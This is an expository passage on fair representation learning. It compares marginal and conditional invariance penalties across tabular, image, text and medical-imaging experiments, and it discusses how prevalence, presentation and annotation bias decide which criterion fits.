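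Each interval has a 5% chance of missing the true difference. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of the two misses is at most the sum of their chances, 10%, so both are right with a probability of at least 90%. If the encoder fails, the designer cannot keep testing new encoders on the same held-out people, because one would eventually pass by luck.

The union bound widens the interval only a little, and small classes widen it more. In the earlier example with 450 held-out repayers, the interval of about 8 points either way would shrink only to 6.6 if repayers were the only class to test. With ten classes, each with a fifth as many held-out examples, the interval would extend about 17 points either way at the same confidence level, and about 23 after dividing the 10% risk among the ten classes.

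The guarantee requires a near-optimal adversary, held-out people drawn independently from the population on which the lender will use the encoder, and samples large enough for the t-test used for the intervals. A formal test is still worthwhile because, in Luo and colleagues' parity experiments, several earlier methods, including LAFTR and CFAIR, met the chosen limit on validation data but often exceeded it on new data.

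Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, study this gap between fairness in training and fairness in use. On COMPAS, they found that it was largest when training data were scarce, and that some fairness methods doubled it compared with ordinary training. They also prove upper limits on its average size. For equalized odds, measured as the sum of the gaps in true and false positive rates, the simplest version is roughly

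average excess on new data ≤ √(2n · I) / (n_min + 2)

where n is the number of training examples, n_min is the size of the smallest combination of group and class, and I is the information that the model's weights hold about the training data, in natural-log units. The lender's smallest combination is the 300 repayers in group 1, which gives a limit of 0.21 · √I. With 500 people in every combination it would be 0.13 · √I. The corresponding limit for demographic parity, which depends only on the sizes of the two groups, is 0.06 · √I.

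A neural network can hold far more than one unit of information about its training data, so this version of the limit often guarantees nothing. Laakom and colleagues therefore derive a second limit that uses only the information in differences between fairness losses, which they can estimate by repeated training. On COMPAS, the second limit closely followed the measured excess. But it applies only to the average over many training runs, so a lender with one finished encoder still needs a held-out test.

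Based on this analysis, they also tried drawing equal numbers from each group in every training batch. With 2,500 training examples from COMPAS and gender as A, this reduced one method's parity gap on new data from 0.026 to 0.003. For equalized odds, the formula suggests balancing all four combinations of group and class. Drawing the same few people more often would not increase n_min, though, so improving the formula's limit requires more data on the rarest combination.

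## Experiments that compare the two kinds of invariance

The cleanest way to compare the two invariances is to train the same encoder twice, once penalising differences between whole groups and once penalising differences between groups within each class. Parikh and colleagues did this on seven prediction tasks in September 2026. Their results mostly favour the class-wise penalty, but the detailed results are less conclusive than the averages suggest.

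### Seven tasks with unequal base rates

Five of the tasks use tabular data. Three of these have sex as A and predict high income on Adult (the census data from earlier sections), a high-level occupation in a Dutch census, and default on Taiwanese credit cards. The other two predict violent crime in US communities, with racial composition as A, and reoffending on COMPAS, with race as A. The last two tasks use chest X-rays to detect edema (fluid in the lungs) and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), again with sex as A.

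To widen the differences in base rates, Parikh and colleagues removed half of the positive examples from the group that had fewer of them, in both the training and the test data. In the Dutch data, this left 20% of women and 62% of men with the positive label. They trained normalizing flows at the strongest penalty setting and averaged three runs. Such flows usually need A to encode a new person, so the invariant models may have had information that the ordinary model lacked. This does not affect the comparison between the two invariances.

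Each cell in the table gives the result for ordinary training, then marginal alignment, then conditional alignment. AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Task | AUROC | Parity gap | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.89, 0.79, 0.86 | 0.40, 0.04, 0.17 | 0.28, 0.40, 0.08 |
| Dutch census | 0.90, 0.71, 0.89 | 0.30, 0.01, 0.27 | 0.05, 0.31, 0.03 |
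| Communities and Crime | 0.85, 0.67, 0.85 | 0.43, 0.05, 0.40 | 0.20, 0.28, 0.28 |
| Taiwan credit | 0.75, 0.68, 0.75 | 0.07, 0.01, 0.04 | 0.08, 0.14, 0.01 |
| COMPAS | 0.71, 0.64, 0.69 | 0.21, 0.02, 0.10 | 0.15, 0.11, 0.04 |
| Edema | 0.84, 0.83, 0.83 | 0.15, 0.01, 0.05 | 0.10, 0.05, 0.02 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.85, 0.84, 0.84 | 0.13, 0.01, 0.04 | 0.09, 0.05, 0.01 |

The Dutch results follow the theory closely. Marginal alignment almost eliminated the parity gap, but it reduced AUROC from 0.90 to 0.71 and raised the equalized-odds gap from 0.05 to 0.31. Conditional alignment kept AUROC at 0.89 and left a parity gap of 27 points. The formula |π₀ − π₁| · |TPR − FPR| predicts a gap of about 26 points, given base rates 42 points apart and 81% accuracy, and assuming the false positive and false negative rates are about equal.

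Unequal base rates explain only part of the predictive performance lost under marginal alignment. In the Dutch data without any removals, the base rates differ by about 30 points, so the two groups' error rates must add up to at least about 0.3. Under marginal alignment they added up to 0.70. Some of the excess came from aligning the whole representation. When Parikh and colleagues aligned only the ordinary model's final score, AUROC fell to 0.81, compared with 0.71 for aligning the whole representation. The parity gap was similar, and the equalized-odds gap was 0.26. A lender that needs parity for one decision would therefore lose less predictive performance by aligning the score.

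They also tried a weaker class-wise penalty, which matches only the groups' average scores within each class. The averages became equal, but the scores were still spread differently in the two groups. As a result, the equalized-odds gap was between 0.05 and 0.08, no real improvement on the 0.055 from ordinary training.

Conditional alignment worsened calibration, as expected. Parikh and colleagues measured this by subtracting each group's average predicted probability from its actual share of positives, then comparing the results between groups. On Adult, the groups differed by 0.02 with ordinary training, 0.15 with conditional alignment and 0.23 with marginal alignment.

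### Where marginal alignment reduced the equalized-odds gap

Marginal alignment also reduced the equalized-odds gap on COMPAS and on both X-ray tasks. The edema results suggest why. Ordinary training produced a parity gap of 15 points, although the base rates differed by only about 10. Conditional alignment reduced the parity gap to 5 points, about the size it would be if error rates were equal across groups. A marginal penalty pushes the parity gap from 15 points towards zero, so the gap passes through values near 5 on the way.

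The results at half weight support this explanation. With the marginal penalty at about half its full weight, the edema model had a parity gap of 7 points and an equalized-odds gap of 0.019. At nearly full weight, the parity gap fell to 1 point, but the equalized-odds gap rose to 0.048. For cardiomegaly, the half-weight marginal penalty gave an equalized-odds gap of 0.010, slightly below the 0.014 from conditional alignment at nearly full weight. Tuning the weight of a marginal penalty can therefore sometimes give the benefit of a conditional one. Parikh and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found benefits from marginal methods because those methods had not fully removed A.

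On the Dutch data, ordinary training already produced nearly equal error rates, so a marginal penalty had little to correct. The Adult result is harder to explain this way, because ordinary training left a large equalized-odds gap and marginal alignment increased it. Part of the reason may be that the aligned scores became almost useless for women. Parikh and colleagues measured how steeply the odds of a high income rise with the model's score, where a slope of 1 is ideal. Marginal alignment reduced the slope among women from 0.96 to 0.06, but the slope among men was 1.34.

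### Doubts about the averages

An appendix table of individual runs contradicts some of the averages for conditional alignment. On Adult, the table lists equalized-odds gaps of 0.41, 0.41 and 0.48, but the reported average is 0.08. The gaps for conditional alignment on the Dutch data are 0.06 or 0.07, slightly larger than with ordinary training, and those on COMPAS are all 0.12, slightly larger than with marginal alignment. The runs for the other two training methods match their averages.

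Other appendix tables agree with the lower figures, so the table of runs may come from a different configuration. If the figures in the table of runs were correct, conditional alignment would clearly improve on ordinary training only on COMPAS, and by only three points. It would still have a higher AUROC than marginal alignment on all five tabular datasets and a much smaller equalized-odds gap on the Dutch data. The X-ray results do not have this problem.

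The Communities and Crime test set contains only 400 communities, and one combination of group and class has fewer than 80 rows. Under conditional alignment, the equalized-odds gap is 0.28 with a standard deviation of 0.16 across the three runs, so it is weak evidence of either success or failure.

The results also depend on the cut-off. For each model, Parikh and colleagues chose the cut-off with the largest TPR − FPR on validation data. With a cut-off of 0.5 instead, the two invariances have the same equalized-odds gap on Adult (0.06), COMPAS (0.05) and Taiwan credit (0.02). On these datasets, the marginally aligned models predict few positives at that cut-off, which limits how large the gap can be. The marginally aligned model's accuracy on Adult is then 78%, about the same as predicting a low income for everyone. On the Dutch data, the gaps still differ widely, at 0.22 and 0.02.

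The test in which base rates changed after training is also weaker evidence for conditional alignment than it seems. The equalized-odds gap stayed small, as described earlier, but any fixed classifier keeps the same true and false positive rates in each group if the people within each group and class do not change, so an ordinary model's gap would have been just as stable. The informative result is that marginal alignment lost parity.

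### Intended and achieved invariance

None of these encoders was exactly invariant. After conditional alignment, the best within-class probe still had an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.57 on the tabular data and about 0.6 on the X-rays. On the tabular data, the two penalties clearly produced different representations. For example, within-class probes on the Dutch data reached an AUROC of 0.79 after marginal alignment and 0.56 after conditional alignment.

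On the X-rays, the two representations were much more alike. Within-class probes for sex reached 0.98 after ordinary training. Marginal alignment reduced this to 0.63 for edema and 0.65 for cardiomegaly, and conditional alignment reduced it to 0.59 and 0.62. The X-ray experiments therefore compare two encoders that had each removed much, but not all, of the information about sex. The final scores were closer to the target. After conditional alignment, a within-class probe given only the final score reached about 0.51 on both tasks.

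Parikh and colleagues first tried adversaries on the X-rays, using eight penalty strengths with five runs at each. Probes could still identify the patient's sex with an AUROC of about 0.95. The equalized-odds gap for edema was 0.033 with an ordinary adversary and 0.074 with the class-aware adversary of Long and colleagues. The larger gap is poor evidence against conditional invariance, because the class-aware adversary would produce marginal invariance at its ideal optimum.

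They also tested 51 configurations of many methods on edema, running each once. These tests measured only whether a probe could recover sex overall. Kernel penalties could bring probes close to chance, but the task AUROC fell from 0.84 to about 0.80. LEACE, which removes information that a linear classifier could use, left enough for nonlinear probes to reach 0.96. Adding random noise to the representation worked if the probe was given one noisy copy of each image, but failed if it could combine several copies. An encoder's stated target therefore does not reliably show what it has removed.

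### The same penalty with and without the label

In 2021, Reimers and colleagues ran a similar comparison for images, where A is a nuisance such as colour. They generated tiny images of a cross or a square. In the 600 training images, every cross was green and every square was violet, but in the test images colour and shape were unrelated. One task was to predict shape, with colour as A, and the other was to predict colour, with shape as A. The table gives the average test accuracy over 100 runs.

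| Training method | Shape as Y | Colour as Y |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.9% | 79.1% |
| HSIC, overall | 74.4% | 59.0% |
| HSIC, class-wise | 84.6% | 86.8% |
| Mutual information, overall | 58.3% | 83.3% |
| Mutual information, class-wise | 84.0% | 87.1% |
| Adversary that receives the label | 74.7% | 75.0% |

Both class-wise penalties outperformed their overall versions by 4 to 28 points. The two versions of HSIC, the kernel measure of dependence from the previous section, had the same weight in the colour task. In the shape task, the overall version's weight was about one-twentieth of the class-wise version's, so that comparison varied the weight as well as the conditioning.

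The last row is evidence against the claim that conditioning on the label explains the improvement. This adversary, from Zhang and colleagues, also receives the label and aims at conditional invariance, yet it did worse than ordinary training in both tasks. Tuning may partly explain this. Reimers and colleagues tuned their own penalties freely but kept the earlier methods' penalty weights within published ranges. They also chose settings on a validation set in which colour and shape were unrelated, which a designer with only biased data could not do.

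The training images also make the conditional penalty's success surprising. Shape almost determines colour, so, as with the bright dogs and dark cats, conditional invariance does not rule out a representation that records only colour. The penalty can act only on the random noise in hue that remains within each class. It probably helped because an encoder that relies on colour also tends to pick up small variations in hue.

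Higher accuracy did not mean that the penalty had achieved invariance. Reimers and colleagues tested every shape classifier for equalized odds on the test images. All 300 classifiers trained with a class-wise penalty failed, as did all 100 from ordinary training. In the colour task, nearly all classifiers of both kinds passed.

Another experiment repeated the HSIC comparison on photographs of cats and dogs, varying the share of dogs with dark fur and matching it with an equal share of cats with light fur. The test photographs had no link between animal and fur colour. Each accuracy in the table is an average of three runs.

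| Dogs with dark fur in training | Ordinary | HSIC, overall | HSIC, class-wise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62.7% | 61.1% | 61.5% |
| 10% | 80.0% | 75.9% | 80.1% |
| 20% | 84.5% | 81.6% | 85.5% |
| 30% | 85.2% | 83.4% | 86.3% |
| 40% | 85.9% | 86.1% | 87.5% |
| 50% | 85.9% | 86.3% | 86.0% |

The class-wise penalty brought no gain at 50%, where fur colour and animal are unrelated, or at 0%, where each class contains only one colour and there are no colour groups to compare within it. The results for 60% to 100% follow a similar pattern, except that at 60% the class-wise penalty did one point worse than ordinary training.

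Across the eight training sets where fur colour was partly linked to the animal, the class-wise penalty beat the overall one by 2.6 points on average. In these photographs, conditioning helped mostly by avoiding harm, since the overall penalty did about 1.8 points worse than ordinary training and the class-wise penalty only about 0.8 points better. Again, the adversary that receives the label did worse than ordinary training, this time in all eleven training sets.

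By contrast, *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning* (2022) reports that giving an adversary the target class substantially improved the trade-off between accuracy and fairness on two text datasets. Label-aware adversaries therefore do not always fail as the one tested on images did.

### Separating the balanced loss from the adversaries

Zhao and colleagues compared their method, CFAIR, with ordinary training, LAFTR, Edwards and Storkey's adversarial method for marginal invariance, and a variant called CFAIR-EO on the Adult and COMPAS datasets. CFAIR-EO keeps CFAIR's class-wise adversaries but replaces its balanced loss for Y with an ordinary one, which separates the effect of the adversaries from that of the balanced loss.

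On Adult, all three class-wise methods reached a small equalized-odds gap, and the marginal adversary reduced the parity gap the most. Every method except CFAIR left a difference of about 12 points between men's and women's overall error rates. CFAIR almost eliminated this difference at the largest penalty weight. CFAIR-EO did not, so the improvement comes from the balanced loss, not from conditional invariance alone.

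The earlier formula for the error gap, |π₀ − π₁| · |FPR − FNR|, explains the difference. The base rates on Adult are about 20 points apart, so under exact equalized odds, a 12-point error gap means that the false positive and false negative rates differ by about 60 points. A head trained with an ordinary loss on these data would miss at least 60% of high earners in both groups. It would treat men and women alike within each class, but mostly by predicting a low income. The balanced loss penalizes missed high earners more heavily, which closes the error gap but increases the total error.

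On COMPAS, where the classes are nearly balanced, every fair method lost accuracy as the penalty weight increased, but CFAIR lost the least. It was also slightly fairer than CFAIR-EO and had slightly lower error. These results suggest that the balanced loss works well with class-wise adversaries when the classes are about equally common, but lowers accuracy more when they are not.

### Levelling down

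A fairness method levels down when it achieves equality by making results worse for the better-off group without improving them for the other. *OxEnsemble* (2025), which covers medical images and other settings with little data, warns that parity criteria often reduce performance for every group. When positives are rare, a classifier that gives everyone the same answer can satisfy these criteria perfectly. The paper favours minimum performance levels for each group in safety-critical fields such as medicine.

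Zhao and colleagues' results imply that CFAIR raised women's error rate on Adult. Women start with the lower error rate, partly because few of them have a high income. If men's error rate starts 12 points higher and the two rates become equal without their sum falling, women's rate must rise by at least 6 points. The sum actually rose under CFAIR, so women's rate rose by more than that. Men's error rate may have fallen, so this was not necessarily levelling down in the strict sense.

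Parikh and colleagues warn that conditional invariance can level down, but their appendix gives no accuracy or error rates for each group, so it cannot confirm that this happened. It does give calibration errors by sex for the X-rays, and predicted probabilities for edema became less reliable for both sexes. Under conditional alignment, the calibration error rose from 0.010 to 0.051 among women and from 0.020 to 0.029 among men. Under marginal alignment, it rose to 0.069 and 0.036 respectively. Matsui Smola and Smola provide more direct evidence of levelling down. They found that equalizing error rates reduced performance only in the group that was easier to predict.

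### Hidden attributes and fair predictions in text

In *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, Shen, Han and colleagues (2022) tested whether removing A from a text representation makes predictions based on it fairer. Their first task was to predict whether a tweet was happy or sad. Of the happy training tweets, 80% were in African American English and 20% in Standard American English, and for sad tweets the shares were reversed. The test set had equal numbers of tweets for each of the four combinations of sentiment and dialect.

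The experiments compared a contrastive penalty that mixes the groups, either overall or within each class, with several other methods. Fairness in the table is 100 minus a summary, across classes, of the gaps between groups in true positive rate, in percentage points. Leakage is a probe's accuracy at identifying the dialect of a text's author.

| Training method | Accuracy | Fairness | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
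| Ordinary | 72.3% | 61.2 | 87.9% |
| Adversaries, overall | 75.6% | 90.4 | 78.8% |
| Contrastive, overall | 75.8% | 88.1 | 54.2% |
| Contrastive, class-wise | 74.1% | 84.1 | 80.1% |
| Dialect supplied to the model | 76.2% | 90.1 | 100.0% |

The overall contrastive penalty did better than the class-wise one on all three measures, including the fairness measure that the class-wise penalty is meant to improve. If A and Y were unrelated in the data, conditional invariance would imply marginal invariance, so a leakage of 80% would mean that the class-wise penalty had also failed to achieve conditional invariance.

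The last method takes the dialect as an input and weights training to keep the model from relying on the link between dialect and sentiment. A probe can recover the dialect perfectly from the model's representation, yet the model's predictions are among the fairest, so a probe's success is not evidence that a model's decisions are unfair.

The second task was to predict which of 28 professions a biography described, with gender as A. The overall contrastive penalty reduced leakage from 98.0% to 76.3%, but fairness fell slightly, from 85.1 to 84.3. The class-wise penalty reduced leakage to 84.9% and left fairness nearly unchanged at 85.2. Contrastive training seems to work poorly when there are many classes. In smaller versions of the task, the overall penalty did better with two professions, while the class-wise penalty had the better trade-off with four, six or eight.

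Across all their methods, Shen and colleagues found almost no correlation between hiding A and making fair predictions (0.07 for the tweets and −0.22 for the biographies). These figures depend on the choice of methods, which included some designed to equalize predictions without hiding A. They do not contradict the theorem that exact conditional invariance guarantees equalized odds, because none of the representations was close to exact invariance.

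The opposite mismatch, in which decisions are fair but the representation still reveals the sensitive attribute, also occurs in tabular data. Cerrato and colleagues found that an adversarial method came close to demographic parity on COMPAS while probes could still recover race. They point out that when A and Y are correlated, a weak classifier can look fair simply because its predictions follow Y less closely.

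### Different test populations

These studies agree most clearly that a strong marginal penalty usually loses more accuracy than a class-wise one when A and Y are correlated in training. This happened on all five of Parikh and colleagues' tabular datasets and in most of Reimers and colleagues' image tests. The tweets are an exception. The marginal penalty scored 1.7 points higher than the class-wise one on the tweets but 3.9 points lower on one of the sets of cat and dog photographs, even though both training sets had the same 80-to-20 imbalance and both test sets were balanced. The type of penalty and its tuning can evidently matter as much as whether it conditions on Y.

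The studies also used different kinds of test data. Reimers and colleagues measured accuracy on images in which A and Y were unrelated, so a model gained nothing by using A, and a perfect classifier could satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds. Parikh and colleagues kept the correlation in their test data, so a perfect classifier must violate demographic parity, and a model can gain accuracy by using proxies for A. The same representation may therefore do well on one kind of test and badly on the other.

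## How the cause of the correlation decides which invariance fits

Whether a test set should keep the training data's link between the sensitive attribute A and the class Y depends on why the link exists. If a disease really is more common in men, the link will still be there when a hospital uses the model. If doctors overlooked the disease in women, the link comes from errors in the records. Both explanations can produce the same table of A and Y, so the table alone can't be used to tell them apart.

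Jones and colleagues trace group differences in medical images to three sources. They distinguish the recorded label Y from the true condition, here called T, and divide the input into features that reflect the condition, X_T, and features that reflect the group, X_A. In a photograph of a skin lesion, X_T would be the lesion and X_A the colour of the surrounding skin.

| Source | What differs between groups | Example with chest X-rays |
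|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | P(T given A) | More of the men than of the women have the disease |
| Presentation | P(X_T given T and A) | One group reaches diagnosis later, so the disease looks more severe |
| Annotation | P(Y given T and A) | Two hospitals label the same findings differently |

*No Fair Lunch* (2023) calls a dataset unbiased if X_A adds nothing to X_T for predicting Y, that is, if Y ⊥ X_A | X_T. Each of the three differences can break this condition, but a dataset that breaks it is not necessarily unfair. A difference in prevalence may come from physiology or from unequal access to care, and deciding whether a model should use it requires knowledge of the field. The paper considers ordinary training appropriate for fair differences in presentation, such as biological ones.

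### Prevalence: the label is more common in one group

Dermatologists sometimes draw a scale next to a skin lesion they suspect is malignant. The scale (A) therefore correlates with malignancy (Y) in their photographs, but not in photographs that patients take of their own skin. Reimers and colleagues use this case to illustrate their model of biased data, in which the lesion's appearance (X_T) determines the label and the image shows both X_T and A. X_T also influences A in the training data, but A and Y are unrelated in later use.

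For linear relationships, they write

A = α · X_T + A*, Y = ζ · X_T

where A* is the part of A that has nothing to do with the lesion. The ideal classifier recovers X_T from the image and outputs Ŷ = ζ · X_T, which is Y itself. Its covariance with A is

cov(Ŷ, A) = ζ · α · var(X_T)

An ideal classifier outputs Ŷ = Y, so its covariance with the sensitive attribute A is Cov(Y, A). This is not zero unless the data are unbiased or the task is trivial, so a marginal penalty pushes the classifier away from the right answer. Holding the label fixed means subtracting from Ŷ and from A whatever Y predicts about each. The ideal classifier's output does not vary within a class, so this leaves nothing of Ŷ. The remaining covariance is therefore zero, and the classifier is conditionally invariant.

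Reimers and colleagues say that their model does not fit a system that predicts absence from work (Y), with sex as A, because pregnancy links A directly to Y. A perfect prediction would still be conditionally invariant, but an employer might not want one if it penalizes women for pregnancy.

The proof also needs X_T to fix the label exactly. Suppose instead that Y = ζ · X_T + ε, where ε is noise unrelated to X_T and A. The best prediction is still ζ · X_T, but its covariance with A once Y is held fixed is now

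ζ · α · var(X_T) · var(ε) / var(Y)

If noise makes up 20% of the variance of Y, a fifth of the original covariance between X_T and A remains after conditioning on Y, so a conditional penalty also works against the best classifier. This is because X_T causes Y in the model. If Y instead causes X_T, and A is linked to X_T only through Y, then X_T ⊥ A | Y holds however noisy the features are. The direction of causation therefore matters whenever the label is uncertain.

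### Whether the label causes the features

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) starts from a different requirement, called counterfactual invariance. A predictor meets it if its output for each individual would have been the same had A been different and everything that A does not affect stayed as it was. When A is a sensitive attribute, this is counterfactual fairness. Nobody can observe the same person with a different A, but the paper proves that such a predictor must satisfy an independence condition that can be tested in ordinary data and that depends on how the data arose. The first three rows of the table are the paper's theorem, and the last comes from *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023).

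| Causal direction | Source of the link between A and Y | Condition on the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Label causes features | Common cause or selection | Ŷ ⊥ A given Y |
| Features cause label | Common cause, no selection | Ŷ ⊥ A |
| Features cause label | Selection on A and Y, no common cause, link purely spurious | Ŷ ⊥ A given Y |
| Features cause label | Selection on A and the features, link purely spurious | Y ⊥ A given Ŷ |

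Selection means that whether a person enters the data depends on the variables named. A link is purely spurious if, given A and the features A does not affect, the rest of the input provides no further information about Y.

The first three results follow from how A could be connected to the features it does not affect, the only ones the predictor may use. When the label causes the features, as a disease causes the marks on an X-ray, A is connected to these features only through Y, so holding Y fixed removes the connection. When the features cause the label, A and the features are each connected to Y but are independent of each other overall, and holding Y fixed would create a connection between them. For example, if someone repaid a loan despite a weak credit file, something else must have helped, and if that is linked to A, the file carries information about A among people who repaid. Selection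 on A and Y connects the features to A through Y, so holding Y fixed removes the connection.

The last row describes a case where neither invariance fits. Suppose that in both groups, 80% of applicants with steady work would repay and 20% of those without it would. Because of where the bank has its branches, two-thirds of its applicants from group 0 have steady work but only one-sixth of those from group 1. The base rates are then 60% and 30%, as in the loan table. A lender that approves everyone with steady work approves 67% of group 0 and 17% of group 1. The true positive rates are 89% and 44% and the false positive rates 33% and 5%, so the decision violates both demographic parity and equalized odds. Yet work status is accurate and predicts the same repayment rates in both groups, so 80% of the approved applicants in each group would repay. Either penalty would make the lender distort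 this information.

Only the second row leads to marginal invariance, and it is unusual for sensitive attributes because it requires something that causes both A and Y. Hardly anything in a lender's or a hospital's data causes a person's sex or race. Veitch and colleagues illustrate this row with product reviews, where A is the sentiment of the text and Y is whether readers found it helpful. If people write more warmly about books, and book buyers also give more helpful votes, the type of product causes both. Anthis and Veitch find that errors in the labels can also lead to marginal invariance, a more relevant case that is covered in the section on annotation.

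In medical imaging the label usually causes the features, which favours conditional invariance. Makar and D'Amour reach the same conclusion for purely spurious correlations without asking what a patient would have been like with a different race or sex. They require only that a model's expected loss stay the same when the correlation between A and Y changes. The weighting method of Puli and colleagues has a similar aim.

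### What the independence conditions leave open

The condition is necessary for counterfactual invariance but not sufficient. Fawkes and Evans (2023) give a counterexample in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*. In lending terms, a bank flips a hidden coin for each applicant and approves members of group 0 on heads and members of group 1 on tails. Half of each group gets a loan, so parity holds exactly, but every applicant would have received the opposite decision as a member of the other group. Fawkes and Evans also prove that no set of independence conditions guarantees that even a small share of predictions would stay the same if group membership changed.

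They also prove that in almost all models with discrete variables, a counterfactually invariant predictor can use only variables that A does not affect. If A affects everything in a person's file, the predictor must give everyone the same output. Anthis and Veitch do show that counterfactual fairness is equivalent to the group conditions, but their assumptions rule out cases like the coin example, where independence results from effects that happen to cancel.

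Enforcing the condition still helped in Veitch and colleagues' experiments on text when it matched the causal direction. In one test, they predicted a review's star rating after altering the words "the" and "a" to carry information about an irrelevant variable. Since reviewers write the text to explain their rating, the label causes the features. After training with a class-wise kernel penalty, switching the altered words changed the predicted rating in 1.4% of reviews. The lowest rate with the marginal penalty was 2.8%, and strong marginal penalties also reduced accuracy.

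In a second test, the label was whether a product belonged to the clothing category, and A was the review's sentiment. The marginal penalty made predictions more sensitive to swapped adjectives than training without a penalty did. When the label was instead a review's helpfulness, which readers judge from the text, the marginal penalty was the correct choice and gave the best accuracy as the link between sentiment and helpfulness changed. Without a penalty, accuracy fell below chance when that link was strongly reversed.

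These results support the practical advice drawn from the theorem, but Veitch and colleagues set the strength of most of the links, and none of the attributes was demographic.

### Presentation: the same label looks different

*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) gives the example of hospitals in different places, which may refer patients for an ultrasound scan at different stages of a disease. Suppose two groups each have 100 patients with the disease. Group 0 has 50 mild and 50 severe cases, while group 1, where referral comes later, has 20 mild and 80 severe. An encoder that gives mild cases Z = 0 and severe cases Z = 1 is informative, but it violates conditional invariance.

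To satisfy the condition without changing anything for group 0, the encoder has to represent 30 severe cases in group 1 as mild.

| | Mild, Z = 0 | Severe, Z = 0 | Severe, Z = 1 | Severe among Z = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0% |
| Group 1 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 60% |

If a clinic read Z = 0 as "treatment can wait", it would be right about everyone in group 0 but wrong about 30 of 50 patients in group 1. Parikh and colleagues describe this severity problem. As in the loan example, the encoder has to pick out the 30 patients using features that reveal their group, so two equally ill patients can get different representations.

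Marginal invariance is no better here. If the disease is equally common in both groups, it also has to hide the 30 extra severe cases, and it may do so by making them look like healthy people instead of mild cases.

Parikh and colleagues cite *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues, 2022) for the claim that such methods treat similar people differently depending on their group. Lohaus and colleagues trained networks to predict attributes such as smiling from photographs of celebrities, with a penalty on the parity gap in the predictions. For 71 of 72 pairs of target and sensitive attribute, a stronger penalty tended to make the sensitive attribute easier to predict from the network's last layer. With attractiveness as the target, a linear classifier could eventually identify gender with 98% accuracy. The networks inferred each person's group and adjusted their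 decisions to it, much as if they used a separate cut-off for each group. Lohaus and colleagues argue that this is likely unlawful in many situations in the United States, where a 1991 amendment forbids different cut-off scores by race or sex in employment tests.

That experiment is only indirect evidence about invariant representations, because the penalty was applied to the predictions and the last layer could still separate the groups. Lohaus and colleagues do not expect the same result from methods that hide A in the last layer, though they think earlier layers may still separate the groups. They also did not test class-wise penalties. The case against conditional invariance rests on the counting argument above, which needs no experiment but applies only where severity, or something like it, differs within a class.

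One reply is to use finer labels. If the classes are healthy, mild and severe, the original encoder gives everyone in a class the same Z and satisfies conditional invariance exactly. For a continuous severity score, a hospital could use the CIRCE penalty of Pogodin and colleagues. Finer labels help only with differences that someone has recorded, so an unknown subtype of the disease cannot become a class. Each additional class also leaves fewer patients to compare within a class.

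Another reply is to weaken the matching requirement. Parikh and colleagues mention requiring only that both groups use the same range of representations. The original encoder already meets this requirement because both groups contain mild and severe cases, but the requirement does not guarantee equalized odds for every head. A hospital could also align only the final disease score and leave Z unchanged. Mild and severe cases might then receive the same high probability of disease while Z still distinguished them for other uses, but the guarantee would cover only that score.

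Neither reply helps if the disease is harder to see in one group. For example, patients in group 1 may be referred later, when the disease is obvious, while it is still faint in group 0. *No Fair Lunch* points out that there is then no reason to expect equal accuracy, so a gap in error rates does not by itself show that the model is biased. Without better scans for group 0, equalizing the rates would mean detecting fewer of the obvious cases in group 1.

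### Annotation: the labels follow different rules

If the labels record past discrimination, conditional invariance accepts them as the standard. Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients each contain 400 people with a disease, but doctors missed 100 of the cases in group 1 and recorded them as healthy. The recorded base rates are then 30% in group 1 and 40% in group 2. An encoder that reproduces the records satisfies conditional invariance. An encoder that identifies the true condition violates it, because among the patients recorded as healthy, only group 1 includes people with the disease.

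| Encoder | Z = 1 among everyone (group 0, group 1) | Z = 1 among recorded positives | Z = 1 among recorded negatives | Sick patients with Z = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded label, Z = Y | 40%, 30% | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 0, 100 |
| True condition, Z = T | 40%, 40% | 100%, 100% | 0%, 14% | 0, 0 |

The encoder that repeats the doctors' mistakes is conditionally invariant, but the correct encoder is not, because the 100 patients it rightly identifies count as false positives. The best argument for marginal invariance is that the correct encoder satisfies it and the other does not.

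Anthis and Veitch describe the same structure in criminal justice. Suppose race affects whether a crime is reported and prosecuted, but not whether a person commits one. They show that a predictor is then counterfactually fair exactly when it satisfies demographic parity, again assuming that effects do not cancel by chance.

But parity corrects only the rate at which each group gets Z = 1. An encoder that gave Z = 1 to the 300 recorded patients in group 1 and to 100 healthy people would also reach 40% in both groups, and it would still miss every patient whom the doctors missed. Against the recorded labels, it would make 100 errors, as many as the encoder that finds the true condition. An encoder could learn to pick the right 100 people only from the images, and only if their disease looks like the disease in correctly labelled patients. Parity also works only if the true rates are equal.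 If 50% of group 1 were sick, the encoder Z = T would fail the marginal test as well.

Anthis and Veitch measured how much of the accuracy lost to bad labels a fair predictor can recover. They added a simulated group to census data, corrupted only that group's income labels, and tested predictors on the clean labels. An ordinary model was 80.3% accurate. A counterfactually fair predictor, which averages the ordinary model's outputs for the two possible groups, reached 82.0% with almost exact parity. A model trained on clean labels reached 86.7%. The fair predictor therefore recovered about a quarter of the lost accuracy.

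Hiding A can also help in a less direct way, which depends on how easily a model can tell the groups apart. By the law of total probability,

P(Y given X) = Σ_a P(Y given X, A = a) · P(A = a given X)

If X reveals the group, a model can learn a separate rule for each group, including a wrong rule for the mislabelled one. Suppose an image indicates a 60% chance of disease, but a quarter of the positives in group 1 are labelled negative. A model that recognises the group learns a probability of 45% for group 1 and, at a 50% cut-off, classifies the patient as healthy. A model that cannot distinguish two equally large groups learns the average, 52.5%, and still predicts disease.

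In an experiment that fits this account, Jones and Glocker relabelled 25% of one group's positives as negative in eleven combinations of medical dataset and attribute, then tested the resulting classifiers on clean labels. The AUROC for identifying the group ranged from 0.64, for sex in retinal photographs, to 0.99, for sex in chest X-rays. The wrong labels caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy when this AUROC was below 0.9, but the mislabelled group tended to lose more when it was above 0.9.

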